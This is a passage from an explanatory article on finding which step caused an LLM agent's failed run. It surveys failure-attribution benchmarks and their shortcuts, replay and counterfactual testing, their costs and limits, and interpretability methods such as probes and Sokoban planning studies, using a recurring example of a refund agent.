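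A stronger test is to change the suspected cause and run the agent again. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want researchers to do this, or use a method that others have validated this way, before claiming that something in an agent's history caused it to fail. That seems right for claims about causes, but labels are still useful without such a test. If 300 of last month's refund runs are labeled as relying on an outdated document, the retailer knows where to look first.

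### Which step was decisive?

The retailer may care more about where the run went wrong than about the category of failure. In benchmarks for this task, a model must name the decisive step, the earliest one whose correction alone would have turned the failed run into a success. The original benchmark, Who&When (2025), contains 184 failed runs by two kinds of agent team. In its first tests, the best methods named the step labelled as decisive in 25.5 per cent of the runs by automatically assembled teams and 8.8 per cent of the runs by a hand-designed team.

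The definition describes an experiment, but models usually apply it by reading the transcript instead of running the experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp quote the description of one such method, AgentLocate, whose judge "approximates this criterion by reasoning over the logged trajectory". The judge has to predict what the agent would have done after a correction, such as whether the refund agent would have kept to the current policy for 34 more steps.

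Benchmarks also define the step to be found differently. Under the Who&When definition, the refund agent's decisive step is probably step 5, because opening the current policy would most likely have led to the right payment. In TraceElephant, the benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), if a later agent has the job of checking an earlier one's work and misses the error, the missed check is the decisive step. If the retailer had required a second agent to approve every refund, the decisive step would be the approval instead of step 5. Naagarajan and Streif look for the first change to the database that makes the correct result impossible to reach, which would be the payment at step 40.

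Annotators who follow the same rule still disagree. In the first round of labelling for TraceElephant, their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the responsible step. Some runs may not have a single decisive step. TRAIL is a benchmark that marks every error it finds, and according to Naagarajan and Streif, 81 per cent of its 143 transcripts with labels contain more than one error.

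### Creating errors to order

One way to avoid arguments about labels is to create the errors deliberately. *Who&When Pro* (2026) starts with a successful run, replays it exactly up to a chosen step and introduces an error there. The agent then continues, and the benchmark keeps the runs that fail. These 12,326 failed runs come from 26 existing benchmarks, and the faulty step in each run is known.

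Models find errors much more easily in such runs. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, tested many methods on four benchmarks. ReCast, their own method, takes the internal representations that a frozen language model forms as it reads a transcript, and trains a small network to rank the steps. It learns from runs with labelled decisive steps. The table compares it with GPT-5.6 Luna, which read the runs one step at a time, and with a random choice:

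| Benchmark | Random choice | GPT-5.6 Luna | ReCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 16% | 32% | 45% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team | 6% | 19% | 33% |
| TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | 13% | 29% | 36% |
| TraceElephant, Magentic-One | 6% | 16% | 27% |
| AFTraj-2K | 11% | 54% | 84% |
| Who&When Pro, text runs | 26% | 64% | 91% |

Captain-Agent and Magentic-One are systems of cooperating agents. Every failure in the first four rows arose naturally. AFTraj-2K mixes natural failures with deliberately introduced ones, and Who&When Pro has only deliberately introduced ones. For the last two rows, ReCast also trained on other runs from the same benchmark, so it could have learned patterns that came from how the benchmark was made.

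Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier to score each step using only the words in that step. In the household-game runs, which come from Who&When Pro, it found the faulty step every time. In another agent system from the same benchmark, it was right in 95 per cent of runs. The classifier can't detect that an action contradicts an earlier observation, so it must have identified the faulty steps from their wording.

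The household-game runs contained an even simpler clue to the faulty step. In 310 of the 311 runs, the agent's written reasoning stopped there, because the agent wrote none after the benchmark resumed the run. Two language models fine-tuned on the faulty-step labels scored 99.7 to 100 per cent. When Xu and Gao filled the gaps with plausible reasoning but left the error in place, the larger model lost 31 to 36 percentage points and the smaller one lost almost all its accuracy. GPT-4.1, which hadn't trained on the labels, lost only 4 points.

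On AFTraj, Xu and Gao found that a word classifier and GPT-4.1 each identified 50.3 per cent of the faulty steps, but the classifier did better on deliberate errors (66 per cent against 48) and GPT-4.1 did better on natural failures (55 per cent against 20). A retailer that chose a tool by its overall score could pick the one that is worse at finding its agent's actual mistakes.

Xu and Gao didn't test ReCast, so these results don't show that it relies on the same clues. ReCast also leads on Who&When and TraceElephant after training on a different collection of runs, which suggests that it has learned something more general. But the scores of 27 to 45 per cent are a better guide to performance on natural failures than the 91 per cent.

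### Always naming the last step

A method can sometimes score well without reading the transcript. Naagarajan and Streif tested a rule that always names the last step of a run. It was right for 67, 88 and 96 per cent of the failures in three sets of τ-bench runs they had collected, and beat every other method they tried on those sets.

This is because most of the agents gave up while the task was still possible, for example by handing the customer to a human. No single action had ruined those runs, so the researchers labelled the point where the agent gave up, which is nearly always at the end. Only 66 of one model's 596 failures (11 per cent) contained an action that made the correct result impossible. When the researchers scored only failures of this kind, the rule did little better than guessing.

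The figures of 67 to 96 per cent therefore apply to three sets full of agents that gave up, and results on other benchmarks can be very different. On the hand-designed team's runs in Who&When, always naming the last step is right 12 per cent of the time. For the automatically assembled teams, the best simple rule is to name the first step, which is right 16 per cent of the time. The refund agent didn't give up, and naming its last step would identify the payment as the error instead of the policy document.

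Naagarajan and Streif propose subtracting the score of the best simple rule from the score of the method. For a method $f$, this gives

$$L = \mathrm{Acc}(f) - A_{\text{pos}},$$

where $\mathrm{Acc}(f)$ is the share of runs in which $f$ names the labelled step, and $A_{\text{pos}}$ is the best accuracy available from always naming the first, middle or last step. On one set of airline runs, a language-model judge scored 41 per cent. After the researchers told it that a run without a ruinous action should get the label where the agent gave up, it scored 85 per cent. That looks impressive, but always naming the last step scores 88, so $L$ is −3 points.

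The jump from 41 to 85 per cent also shows how much of a judge's apparent error can come from interpreting the question differently. The judge had tended to pick an early cause, which might well have been more useful to an engineer.

Changing the last step is also a poor way to repair many failed runs. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) used simulated office tasks, including late-delivery claims where one of the documents was an outdated policy. A language model read each failed run and chose one action to replace, and the original agent continued from there. GPT-6.1 Sol's corrections raised the success rate by 45 points when it could choose the step, but by only 28 points when it had to change the last one.

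Finding the expected step and repairing the run were different skills. In place of a label, Canale and Soulis treated the step that the other models chose most often as the expected one, and ranked 13 models by how often they chose it. GPT-6 Astra ranked first on this measure but eighth by the success of its repairs.

### What the transcript leaves out

A reader can only use what the software recorded. The Who&When transcripts contain what the agents wrote but not the instructions and messages they received. According to Chen and colleagues, in at least 21 per cent of Who&When cases developers can't reliably tell from these outputs what went wrong.

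Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant to measure how much the missing information matters. It contains 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with the full input to every step, the tool results and a description of how the system works. The most accurate method that only read the record was an agent that could search it. This agent named the right step in 30 per cent of runs with the full record and 17 per cent with only the outputs. Removing only the inputs reduced its accuracy to 19 per cent, so the inputs account for most of the difference.

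For the refund agent, the missing input might be the list of search results at step 4. If the list includes the current policy just below the old one, the agent could have chosen the current one. If the current policy isn't there, the fault lies mainly with the search tool. The log also has to contain what the model received. In the runs Sehgal examined, software had shortened many tool results before the model saw them, so a log of the original results would make the agent appear to have ignored evidence it never received.

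The main TraceElephant scores come from tests that gave the method the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, accuracy with the full record fell from 30 to 26 per cent. A retailer investigating a complaint will often know the right refund, but a system that checks every run automatically won't have the correct answer to work from.

### Learning to find the step without labels

Labelling decisive steps by hand is slow, so several groups have looked for other ways to train a system to find them. *AgenTracer* (2026) creates labels automatically by re-running failed runs with corrections and by putting faults into successful ones. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) uses only successful runs, 103 of them, and looks for steps in a failed run that depart from the usual pattern. That avoids labels, but it can flag unusual steps that are harmless and can miss mistakes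 that look normal, such as opening an outdated document instead of the current one.

Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, learn from runs that are known to have failed, without knowing where. Their method, SOAP, has a frozen language model read the runs and turns each step into a list of numbers, $v_t$. Most steps are ordinary even in a failed run, so the main patterns in these numbers mostly describe ordinary behaviour. SOAP finds the patterns with a singular value decomposition, which breaks the data down into separate directions, and selects a band of them. A step that fits these directions poorly gets a high error score:

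$$S_t = \frac{1}{q_t + \epsilon}.$$

Here $q_t$ measures the fit. SOAP computes it by projecting $v_t$ onto each direction in the band, squaring the results and averaging them. The small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero.

These scores often point too late in the run. In one Who&When run, a wrong click at step 12 takes the agent to an irrelevant web page, and its later attempts to recover look worse than the click itself. SOAP therefore passes some of the suspicion back. It uses the language model's attention weights to estimate $w_{i,t}$, the share of step $t$'s attention to earlier steps that goes to step $i$, and calculates a new score:

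$$\tilde S_i = S_i + \gamma\,\frac{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}\,S_t}{\sum_{t>i} w_{i,t}}.$$

The fraction is the average error score of the later steps, weighted by how much each one depends on step $i$. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much this average counts.

Suppose only three steps of the refund run matter: opening the old document scores 7, the note at step 20 scores 2 and the payment scores 8. The note depends entirely on the document, and the payment depends equally on both. With $\gamma = 1$, the document's new score is 7 + (1 × 2 + 0.5 × 8)/1.5 = 11. The note's is 2 + 8 = 10, and the payment's stays at 8 because nothing follows it. The document now correctly ranks first. But if the note had looked more suspicious and scored 6 initially, it would have ranked first, with 14 to the document's 13.7.

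With Qwen3.5-9B as the frozen model, SOAP identified the right step in 48 per cent of Who&When test runs by automatically assembled teams and 34 per cent of those by the hand-designed team. The best competing method using the same model reached 40 and 22 per cent, respectively. The comparison on the hand-designed team used only 29 runs at a time, so SOAP's lead there amounts to about four runs. On TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, SOAP reached 23 per cent, while a system that used GPT-4o to analyse each run and verify its findings reached 28 per cent.

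SOAP also needs some labels. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used labelled decisive steps from a fifth of the runs in each set to choose the band of directions, the value of $\gamma$ and which of the language model's layers to use. A retailer with no labelled failures would have to reuse another agent's settings or guess.

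## What does re-running the agent from an earlier step reveal?

When an agent works in software, an analyst can often use replay to test which step was decisive, instead of judging it from the transcript. For the refund agent, replay means restoring the retailer's databases and the agent's history to their state just before step 5, opening the current policy document instead of the old one, and letting the agent continue.

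If the agent now pays €20, the correction may have worked, or the result may be due to chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, and a customer can reply differently the second time. Even with the old document, the refund agent pays the right sum in one run out of ten. An analyst therefore has to repeat the replay and decide whether to let chance events vary each time or keep them as they were in the original run.

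### Fresh chance events or the original ones

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, distinguish counterfactuals from the interventional distribution, which describes what might happen if the agent took a certain action now. Both come from a structural causal model, which writes each new state as a function of the previous state, the action and some noise:

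$$S_{t+1} = g(S_t, A_t, U_t).$$

The noise $U_t$ represents all the randomness at step $t$. A counterfactual uses noise consistent with the original run, as in the earlier method for separating skill from luck, while a replay with fresh randomness draws new noise.

Nobody observes the noise, and this makes counterfactuals hard to pin down. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes, in which the original action led to outcome 2. One way to model chance is to draw a number between 0 and 1 and give each outcome an interval as wide as its probability. With the intervals in the order 1, 2, 3, 4, outcome 2 means that the number lay between 0.25 and 0.5. Under the alternative action, that range belongs to outcome 3. With the order 1, 2, 4, 3, it belongs to outcome 4:

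| Outcome | Probability, original action | Probability, alternative action | Counterfactual, order 1-2-3-4 | Counterfactual, order 1-2-4-3 | Counterfactual, Gumbel-Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (observed) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |

The last column uses the model that Oberst and Sontag propose. It adds an independent random number $G_j$, drawn from a Gumbel distribution, to the log-probability of each outcome and picks the largest total:

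$$S_{t+1} = \arg\max_j \bigl[\log P(j \mid S_t, A_t) + G_j\bigr].$$

Under this model, another outcome can replace the observed one only if the new action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Outcome 3 is therefore impossible, because the new action makes it less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. The rule is sensible, but no data can confirm it, because all three models predict the same results for fresh runs.

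Counterfactuals also depend on the model of the environment. Oberst and Sontag trained a treatment policy on 1,000 simulated patients with sepsis, using a model that left out blood glucose. Standard estimates rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was worse. In about 10 per cent of the cases, the model implied that a patient who died would most likely have lived under the new policy. In one of these cases, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The counterfactual was wrong, but it led to a case in which a doctor could recognise the error.

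Tsirtsis, De and Gomez Rodriguez (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, use the same model to search for a better version of a past run that differs in at most $k$ actions. Let $h(s,r,c)$ be the best expected reward over the last $r$ steps from state $s$, with $c$ changes still available. For each action, define

$$q(s,a,c) = R(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P_\tau(s' \mid s,a)\,h(s', r-1, c),$$

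where $R$ is the immediate reward and $P_\tau$ is the counterfactual probability of the next state, given what happened in the run. The method then compares keeping the original action $a_t$ with spending one change on another action:

$$h(s,r,c) = \max\Bigl\{q(s,a_t,c),\ \max_{a \neq a_t} q(s,a,c-1)\Bigr\}.$$

One test of this method used the records of 73 people who had received therapy for depression, with the theme of each weekly session as the action. Changing up to three themes improved the expected result by more than 3 per cent for only a fifth of the patients. For one patient the improvement was 9.5 per cent, mostly from switching to a different technique when the depression began to worsen. A researcher from the original trial found this advice sensible, but nobody can repeat the patient's treatment to check it.

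The therapy model had five levels of severity and 11 themes. A language-model agent's history can't be described with such a short list of states, so researchers who replay these agents usually let chance events vary. Their results describe what tends to follow from a changed step, which may differ from what would have followed in the original run.

### Changing the situation instead of the action

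Some explanations change the input and show what the system would then decide. If a bank's classifier refuses a loan, for example, the explanation might be that it would have approved the application if the applicant had earned €3,000 more. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022) argue in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* that researchers can't simply reuse this idea for agents, whose decisions come in sequence and serve longer-term goals.

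Two situations can look alike but be many actions apart, so *RACCER* (2023) measures the distance to an alternative situation by the number of actions needed to reach it. It also favors situations that the agent's own policy is likely to reach. Suppose a clerk asks what would have made the refund agent pay €20 at step 40. A history with the current refund policy in place of the old one differs from the actual history by only one document. But if the agent has already promised the customer €10, no further actions can lead to a history without that promise.

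Replay avoids much of this problem because it starts from a situation the agent was actually in and can replace an action with one the agent could have taken.

### Re-running a line of reasoning

Reasoning without tools is the easiest thing to re-run, since the only thing to restore is the text so far. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems that it solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. They went back to the start of each sentence in a solution and let the model write a new sentence and continue to an answer, 100 times. A sentence's importance is

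$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\bigr],$$

where $A$ is the answer reached after the original sentence $S$, $A'$ is the answer reached after a replacement $T$, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far two distributions differ. The condition $T \not\approx S$ drops replacements that mean much the same as the original, because they reveal little about what happens without it.

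In one problem, the model had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs three binary digits and the other four 6s need four each. The model first headed for 20, which comes from counting four for every digit, and its accuracy in re-runs declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12. Accuracy rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model set out to convert the number to decimal. An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer at once, didn't detect this sentence's effect because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

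Across 20 solutions, sentences in which the model made a plan or expressed doubt influenced the answer more than calculations did. This makes sense if the model would have done the calculation anyway once it had the plan. The refund agent's arithmetic at step 40 is similar, because almost any continuation from the old document would contain it.

### Re-running an agent with tools

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, defines five changes an analyst can make at a step: draw the action again from the same model, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history, or switch to another model from that step on. Using the earlier probabilities, and assuming that the search at step 4 always returns the same results, replays of the refund agent would come out as follows:

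| Change | Chance of the right refund |
|---|---|
| Draw step 4 again | 0.70 |
| Draw step 5 again | 0.70 |
| Force the agent to open the current document at step 5 | 0.90 |
| Draw step 6 again | 0.10 |

Sampling step 5 again gives 0.70 because the agent reopens the old document a quarter of the time. The filter that Bogdan and colleagues use would discard those repeats and give 0.90.

Step 4 appears to matter as much as step 5, although nothing went wrong there, because a replay from step 4 gives the agent another chance at step 5. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which drawing again still has a statistically clear effect. With about 10 replays per step, this rule selects step 5, because the agent would recover only about once from step 6. With 100 replays, the agent would recover about 10 times from step 6, which is a clear effect, so the rule would select a later step. Requiring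 a minimum effect size would make the answer less dependent on the number of replays.

### When either of two errors is enough

Suppose the refund agent opens the old policy at step 5 and also looks up the wrong order at step 18. Either mistake alone makes the refund wrong. To keep the numbers simple, assume that the agent makes each mistake a quarter of the time, never recovers from one, and makes no others. The chance of the right refund after each correction is then:

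| Correction | Rest of the run stays as it was | Agent continues afresh |
|---|---|---|
| Step 5 only | 0 | 0.75 |
| Step 18 only | 0 | 0 |
| Both steps | 1 | 1 |

The run contains two obvious errors but no decisive step, because it would still fail if only one error were corrected and the rest stayed the same. Such a failure is overdetermined, and Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of reasoning doesn't fully handle this problem either.

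When the agent continues afresh, step 5 seems responsible, but only because the agent also redoes step 18. If it looked up the wrong order every time, perhaps because the customer had two similar orders, correcting step 5 would not help here either.

Shah uses Shapley values to divide the responsibility among the steps. For any group of steps, the agent keeps the original actions in that group and redraws all the others, and the payoff is the probability of failure. If the agent redraws both mistakes, it fails with probability 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. If it keeps at least one, it always fails. The first mistake to join the group therefore adds 0.56 to the probability of failure and the second adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.28.

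Shah tested the estimator on an artificial task that failed only if two errors both occurred, each with a probability of 0.3. The effect to divide between the errors was 1 − 0.3² = 0.91, and the estimator gave them shares of 0.44 and 0.45. Correcting either error is enough in that task, whereas the refund agent needs two corrections, but the scores are equal in both cases. To tell the cases apart, an analyst would have to replay the run with pairs of corrections, and a run of 66 steps has 2,145 pairs.

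Keeping some steps and redrawing others can also produce runs that make little sense. For example, the agent might read the current policy at step 5 but then have to repeat its original note that the refund is 10 per cent.

### Recoveries the agent would have made anyway

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) uses replay to repair failed runs. A language model proposes three corrected versions of a step, and the step counts as responsible if any of them leads to success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (43 per cent) on four benchmarks.

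That figure probably overstates what replay achieved. On the two web-search benchmarks, a language model predicted how each changed run would end, and a manual check of 30 repairs per benchmark confirmed 86 to 91 per cent of them. The model that proposed corrections also saw the right answer. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate by 21 percentage points on one of these benchmarks, where the full method had repaired only 22 per cent of failures.

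The rule can also count a harmless step as responsible when the agent is able to recover by itself. If the refund agent recovers in 10 per cent of continuations, at least one of three attempts will succeed 27 per cent of the time, even when the step was harmless.

To remove such recoveries, Canale and Soulis compare each correction with a paired placebo, in which the agent's original action runs again at the same step. With $Y = 1$ for a successful continuation and 0 for a failed one, the score for replacing action $a_t$ with $a'$ is

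$$\hat\rho(t,a') = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a') - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{j=1}^{5} Y_j(t,a_t).$$

The 62 failures studied averaged 66 steps and came from agents that had failed the same task repeatedly. Of the 13 language models that chose corrections, Grok 4.7 raised the success rate most, by 51.3 points (95 per cent interval 40 to 63). The smallest gain was 32.3 points, and none of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after adjustment for multiple comparisons.

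When Canale and Soulis replayed the original action at a random step as a placebo, the agents succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. Subtracting the placebo lowered the models' scores by much less, between 2 and 12 points, because the models mostly chose late steps from which agents rarely recovered. The placebo matters more for replays from early steps, because the agent has more decisions to make again.

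One late-delivery case shows how much the details of a correction matter. Seven models rewrote an email at step 43 of 44, and all five continuations of each rewrite succeeded, compared with one of five for the placebo. Another model changed the refund amount at step 42. None of its five continuations succeeded, compared with three of five for the placebo, so this correction scored −60.

A successful repair doesn't necessarily show where a failure began. As Canale and Soulis point out, an agent that skips a policy at step 5 and pays the wrong refund at step 40 can succeed after a correction at either step. Either correction is fine for an operator who wants the right payment, but a developer would learn more from the one at step 5.

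The benchmark also contains failures that resemble the overdetermined refund. In the 13 runs where the automatic checker found three or more kinds of fault, the models' corrections raised the success rate by only 13 points on average. In 12 runs with a missing or incomplete email and a missing refund, the gain was 74 points. For five of the 62 failures, no model's correction ever worked.

These results apply to stable failures, and 41 of the 62 came from one small model. Canale and Soulis also gave a stronger agent 210 attempts at late-delivery tasks. Only three of its failures recurred, and replaying the agent's own actions led to success 60 to 80 per cent of the time. When an agent fails only occasionally, trying again may fix most failures, in which case replay reveals little about their causes.

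### Does the restored run match the original?

A replay is informative only if the software restores everything that affects the run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this in 24 situations from a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a language model. They saved and restored each situation, then compared the continuation with the live run. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the saved ones, but 9 of the 24 continuations diverged from the live run when tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and 20 diverged when the failure rate was 20 per cent.

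The cause was the random-number generator that decided when a tool failed. It produces a fixed stream of numbers, and the saved copy didn't record the current position in that stream. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the position, all 24 continuations matched the live run. Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because five copies of each situation started from the same wrong position and agreed every time.

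The divergence never changed the final result because the program kept retrying failed calls. A language-model agent might react differently to a failed call. For example, the refund agent might ask the customer for the order number after a failed order lookup, which would change the rest of the conversation. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure this.

The language model is another source of divergence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeatedly sent three requests to a hosted model with the same random seed. They could compare four pairs of responses, and none matched. A model they served themselves reproduced its responses to all 34 calls. An analyst who can't reproduce the model's output has to compare success rates over many runs, which is why Shah reports how often a replayed action matches the original.

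Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose a standard that requires an executed test for any claim about causes, and also a replay certificate, which measures how well restored runs agree with the live run. A claim about the exact course of one run requires an exact match under the same chance events. For a claim about success rates, restored and live runs need only have similar rates, within a margin that the researchers fix in advance. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no such measurement reported for any of the replay methods they reviewed, and their own experiments don't apply the full standard.

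Canale and Soulis partly achieve this. Their simulated office has no random events, and before making a change, their software repeats every recorded action and checks that each observation matches the recorded one.

### Changing only what the agent sees

An analyst can also leave the world as it is and edit the agent's history. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four ways to do this:

| Change | What the analyst does | Example with the refund agent |
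|---|---|---|
| Healed history | Corrects an error in place | Changes the note at step 20 from 10 to 20 per cent |
| Provenance swap | Keeps the text but attributes it to another source | Presents the agent's note as a colleague's message |
| Placebo history | Substitutes harmless text of the same length | Replaces the note with an equally long remark about opening hours |
| Counterfactual injection | Inserts an error into a history without one | Adds the wrong note to a run that used the current policy |

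Each change tests a different explanation. If the agent pays €20 after the correction, the content of the note mattered. If it checks a colleague's note but not its own, the source mattered. In an earlier experiment that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, moving identical wrong claims between a model's own reasoning and messages from users or tools changed how often models corrected them by 23 to 93 percentage points. The placebo history tests whether the agent did worse simply because its history was long.

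Editing the history doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as promising the customer €10, so correcting the note shows only how the note affects the payment with everything else unchanged. To measure the full effect of opening the old document, the analyst has to re-run the agent from step 5.

### What a full test costs

Suppose an analyst tests a correction at every step of a run of $T$ steps, with five continuations for the correction and five for the placebo. If each continuation runs to the original end, the total number of agent steps is

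$$10 \sum_{t=1}^{T} (T - t + 1) = 5T(T+1) \approx 5T^2.$$

This comes to 8,200 steps for a 40-step run, about 22,000 for a 66-step run and about 800,000 for a 400-step run. The agent also rereads its history at each step. If every step adds 500 tokens and the model can't reuse anything from earlier calls, it processes about 490 million tokens for the 66-step run and 107 billion for the 400-step run.

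Five continuations are also few for so many tests. If an agent recovers 10 per cent of the time and a correction has no effect, there is still about a 5 per cent chance that the correction will appear to raise the success rate by 40 percentage points or more. Over 66 steps, that would produce around three false leads.

Canale and Soulis limited the amount of replay by having a language model choose one step to test per failure. Their whole study, including development and pilots, took 39,451 continuation steps, whereas testing every step of all 62 failures would have taken at least 1.3 million. This approach depends on the model's choice, because replay can show that a proposed correction works but can't find a better one that wasn't proposed.

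An analyst could also use binary search, replaying the agent from the middle of the run and then moving earlier or later depending on how often it succeeds. This needs only about seven starting points for a run of 66 steps. But the method relies on the chance of success dropping once and staying low, which would not hold if the agent nearly recovered at step 30 and then made another mistake.

### Actions that cannot be undone

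Replay works best in a simulation or a sandbox, a separate copy of the software where actions have no outside effects. Shah excludes real tools with side effects. The retailer could replay the refund agent with the payment tool disconnected and record the sum it tries to pay, which is enough to show whether the agent made the mistake. But the retailer can't take back a sent email, and restoring its own database won't undo later changes to a courier's website.

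The customer is harder to restore, because the original replies can be reused only while the agent sends the same messages. Once the agent writes something different, a simulated customer has to take over, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is. For example, a message that calms the simulated customer might have made the real one angrier.

When mistakes are irreversible, catching them beforehand is more useful than explaining them afterwards. Canale and Soulis therefore also had five models supervise recorded runs as if they were live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund or an email, the supervising model could let the action go ahead or replace it, but it could replace only one action per run. It wasn't told whether the run would fail, and 25 of the 87 runs had succeeded.

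GPT-6.1 Sol raised the success rate by 45.2 points when it read complete failed runs, but by only 30.6 points on the same failures when it acted as a live supervisor. Three other models that did both tasks showed no significant difference, so the gap may be specific to GPT-6.1 Sol. It tended to intervene early, and 81 per cent of its interventions on failing runs made the agent read something, such as a document or an order, compared with 41 to 48 per cent for the other supervisors. The agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake.

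## Can the model's internal activations explain a long run?

Reading transcripts and replaying runs both examine only the text that goes into the language model and the actions that come out. Suppose the outdated policy document showed its issue date at the top. The retailer might want to know whether the refund agent registered that date at step 5 and used the document anyway. The agent's written reasoning may not mention it. Replaying the step with a different date would show whether the date affects the agent's behaviour, but an agent can register something without acting on it. To find out whether it registered the date, an analyst would have to look at the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its activations and weights.

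### Probes, features and graphs

At each token, every layer of a language model produces an activation vector $h$, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. A probe is a small classifier that predicts something from this vector. A linear probe gives each possible answer $k$ a score $w_k^\top h$ and picks the highest. An analyst could collect activations from runs with current documents and runs with outdated ones, then train a probe to tell them apart. If the probe succeeded, the activations would contain information about which kind of document was present, but the model might not use it.

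A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions $d_i$ and rebuilds each activation vector from a few of them:

$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i, \quad \text{with most } f_i = 0.$$

Each direction is a feature, and someone then has to work out what it stands for, usually by reading the passages where it is most active.

An attribution graph shows how features at earlier tokens and layers contributed to later features, and finally to one output token. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 3.5 to continue a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". They found that the model's activations already represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line.

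### One token in a long run

These tools usually explain what happens at one token, or in one pass through the network. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations. If each step of the refund run adds 500 tokens and 50 features are active at each token, a 40-step run has a million feature activations in a single layer, and a 400-step run has ten million.

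One remedy is to average the activations over each turn of the conversation and train the autoencoder on the averages. With one turn per step, this would reduce the 400-step run to 20,000 feature activations. In Anthropic's tests, a language model preferred the averaged features as a full description of a turn 77 per cent of the time. But it picked the right turn out of ten only 74 per cent of the time with averaged features, compared with 95 per cent with ordinary features, which often contain specific phrases from the text. The old and current refund policies differ in such details, so averaged features could miss the difference.

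Even a complete account of how the model produced every token would not fully explain how earlier steps affect later ones. The refund agent's model carries only text from step 5 to step 40. An agent with file access could also store the old rate in a file and read it 300 steps later. An attribution graph for step 40 therefore has the same limit as feature attribution. It could link the "10 per cent" in the agent's note to "€10", but it could not show how the agent came to write the note.

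Some developers move even more of the agent's memory outside the network. *Beyond Memory* (2026) describes systems that keep written summaries of what the agent believes, or audited records of requirements and established facts. Anyone can read these records without a probe. Some software shortens the history before the model reads it, as *CoACT* (2026) does for coding agents. An analyst then has to compute the activations from the shortened version.

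### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The clearest success in explaining sequential behaviour from internal activations comes from work on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. The most studied network has three layers, which it runs three times before each move, and a memory that persists between moves. Each layer keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board. Nobody programmed the network to plan, and it has no separate model of the game.

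*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) used linear probes to look for plans in an agent's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never". Another predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. The correct answers came from the rest of the game. Each probe took as input only the 32 activations for its own square and had 160 parameters, so it had little capacity to solve the puzzle itself. The probes still did far better than probes given the visible board.

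The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and sometimes changed when the original route was blocked. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plans became more accurate.

To test whether the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and the vector for the right direction to the start of the long one:

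$$g' = g + w_k,$$

where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers for a square. They counted a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also added random vectors of similar size:

| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way: probe / random | Agent pushes a box the long way: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 34% | 56% / 32% |
| 2 | 90% / 30% | 73% / 31% |
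| 3 | 99% / 28% | 81% / 4% |

Random edits sometimes worked too, presumably because disrupting the short route can be enough. Their success rates varied widely, but the gap between random and targeted edits is still large in most rows. The decoded plan also switched to the long route after the targeted edit, which suggests that the agent behaved differently because its plan had changed.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder test on standard difficult levels. The box probe predicted pushes up to 50 steps ahead with more than 90 per cent accuracy. Changing its prediction for a box changed the push as intended in 49 per cent of cases, or 82 per cent if any of the three other directions counted. The probe for the agent's own steps also predicted well, but changing its prediction changed the agent's next step only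 7 per cent of the time. Most edits also had no lasting effect, because the network usually found a better plan once the researchers stopped intervening.

The probes also helped explain why the agent sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which looks pointless from outside. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the agent's decoded plan changes 60 per cent faster during these circles than at other times, so it seems to circle to gain time to plan.

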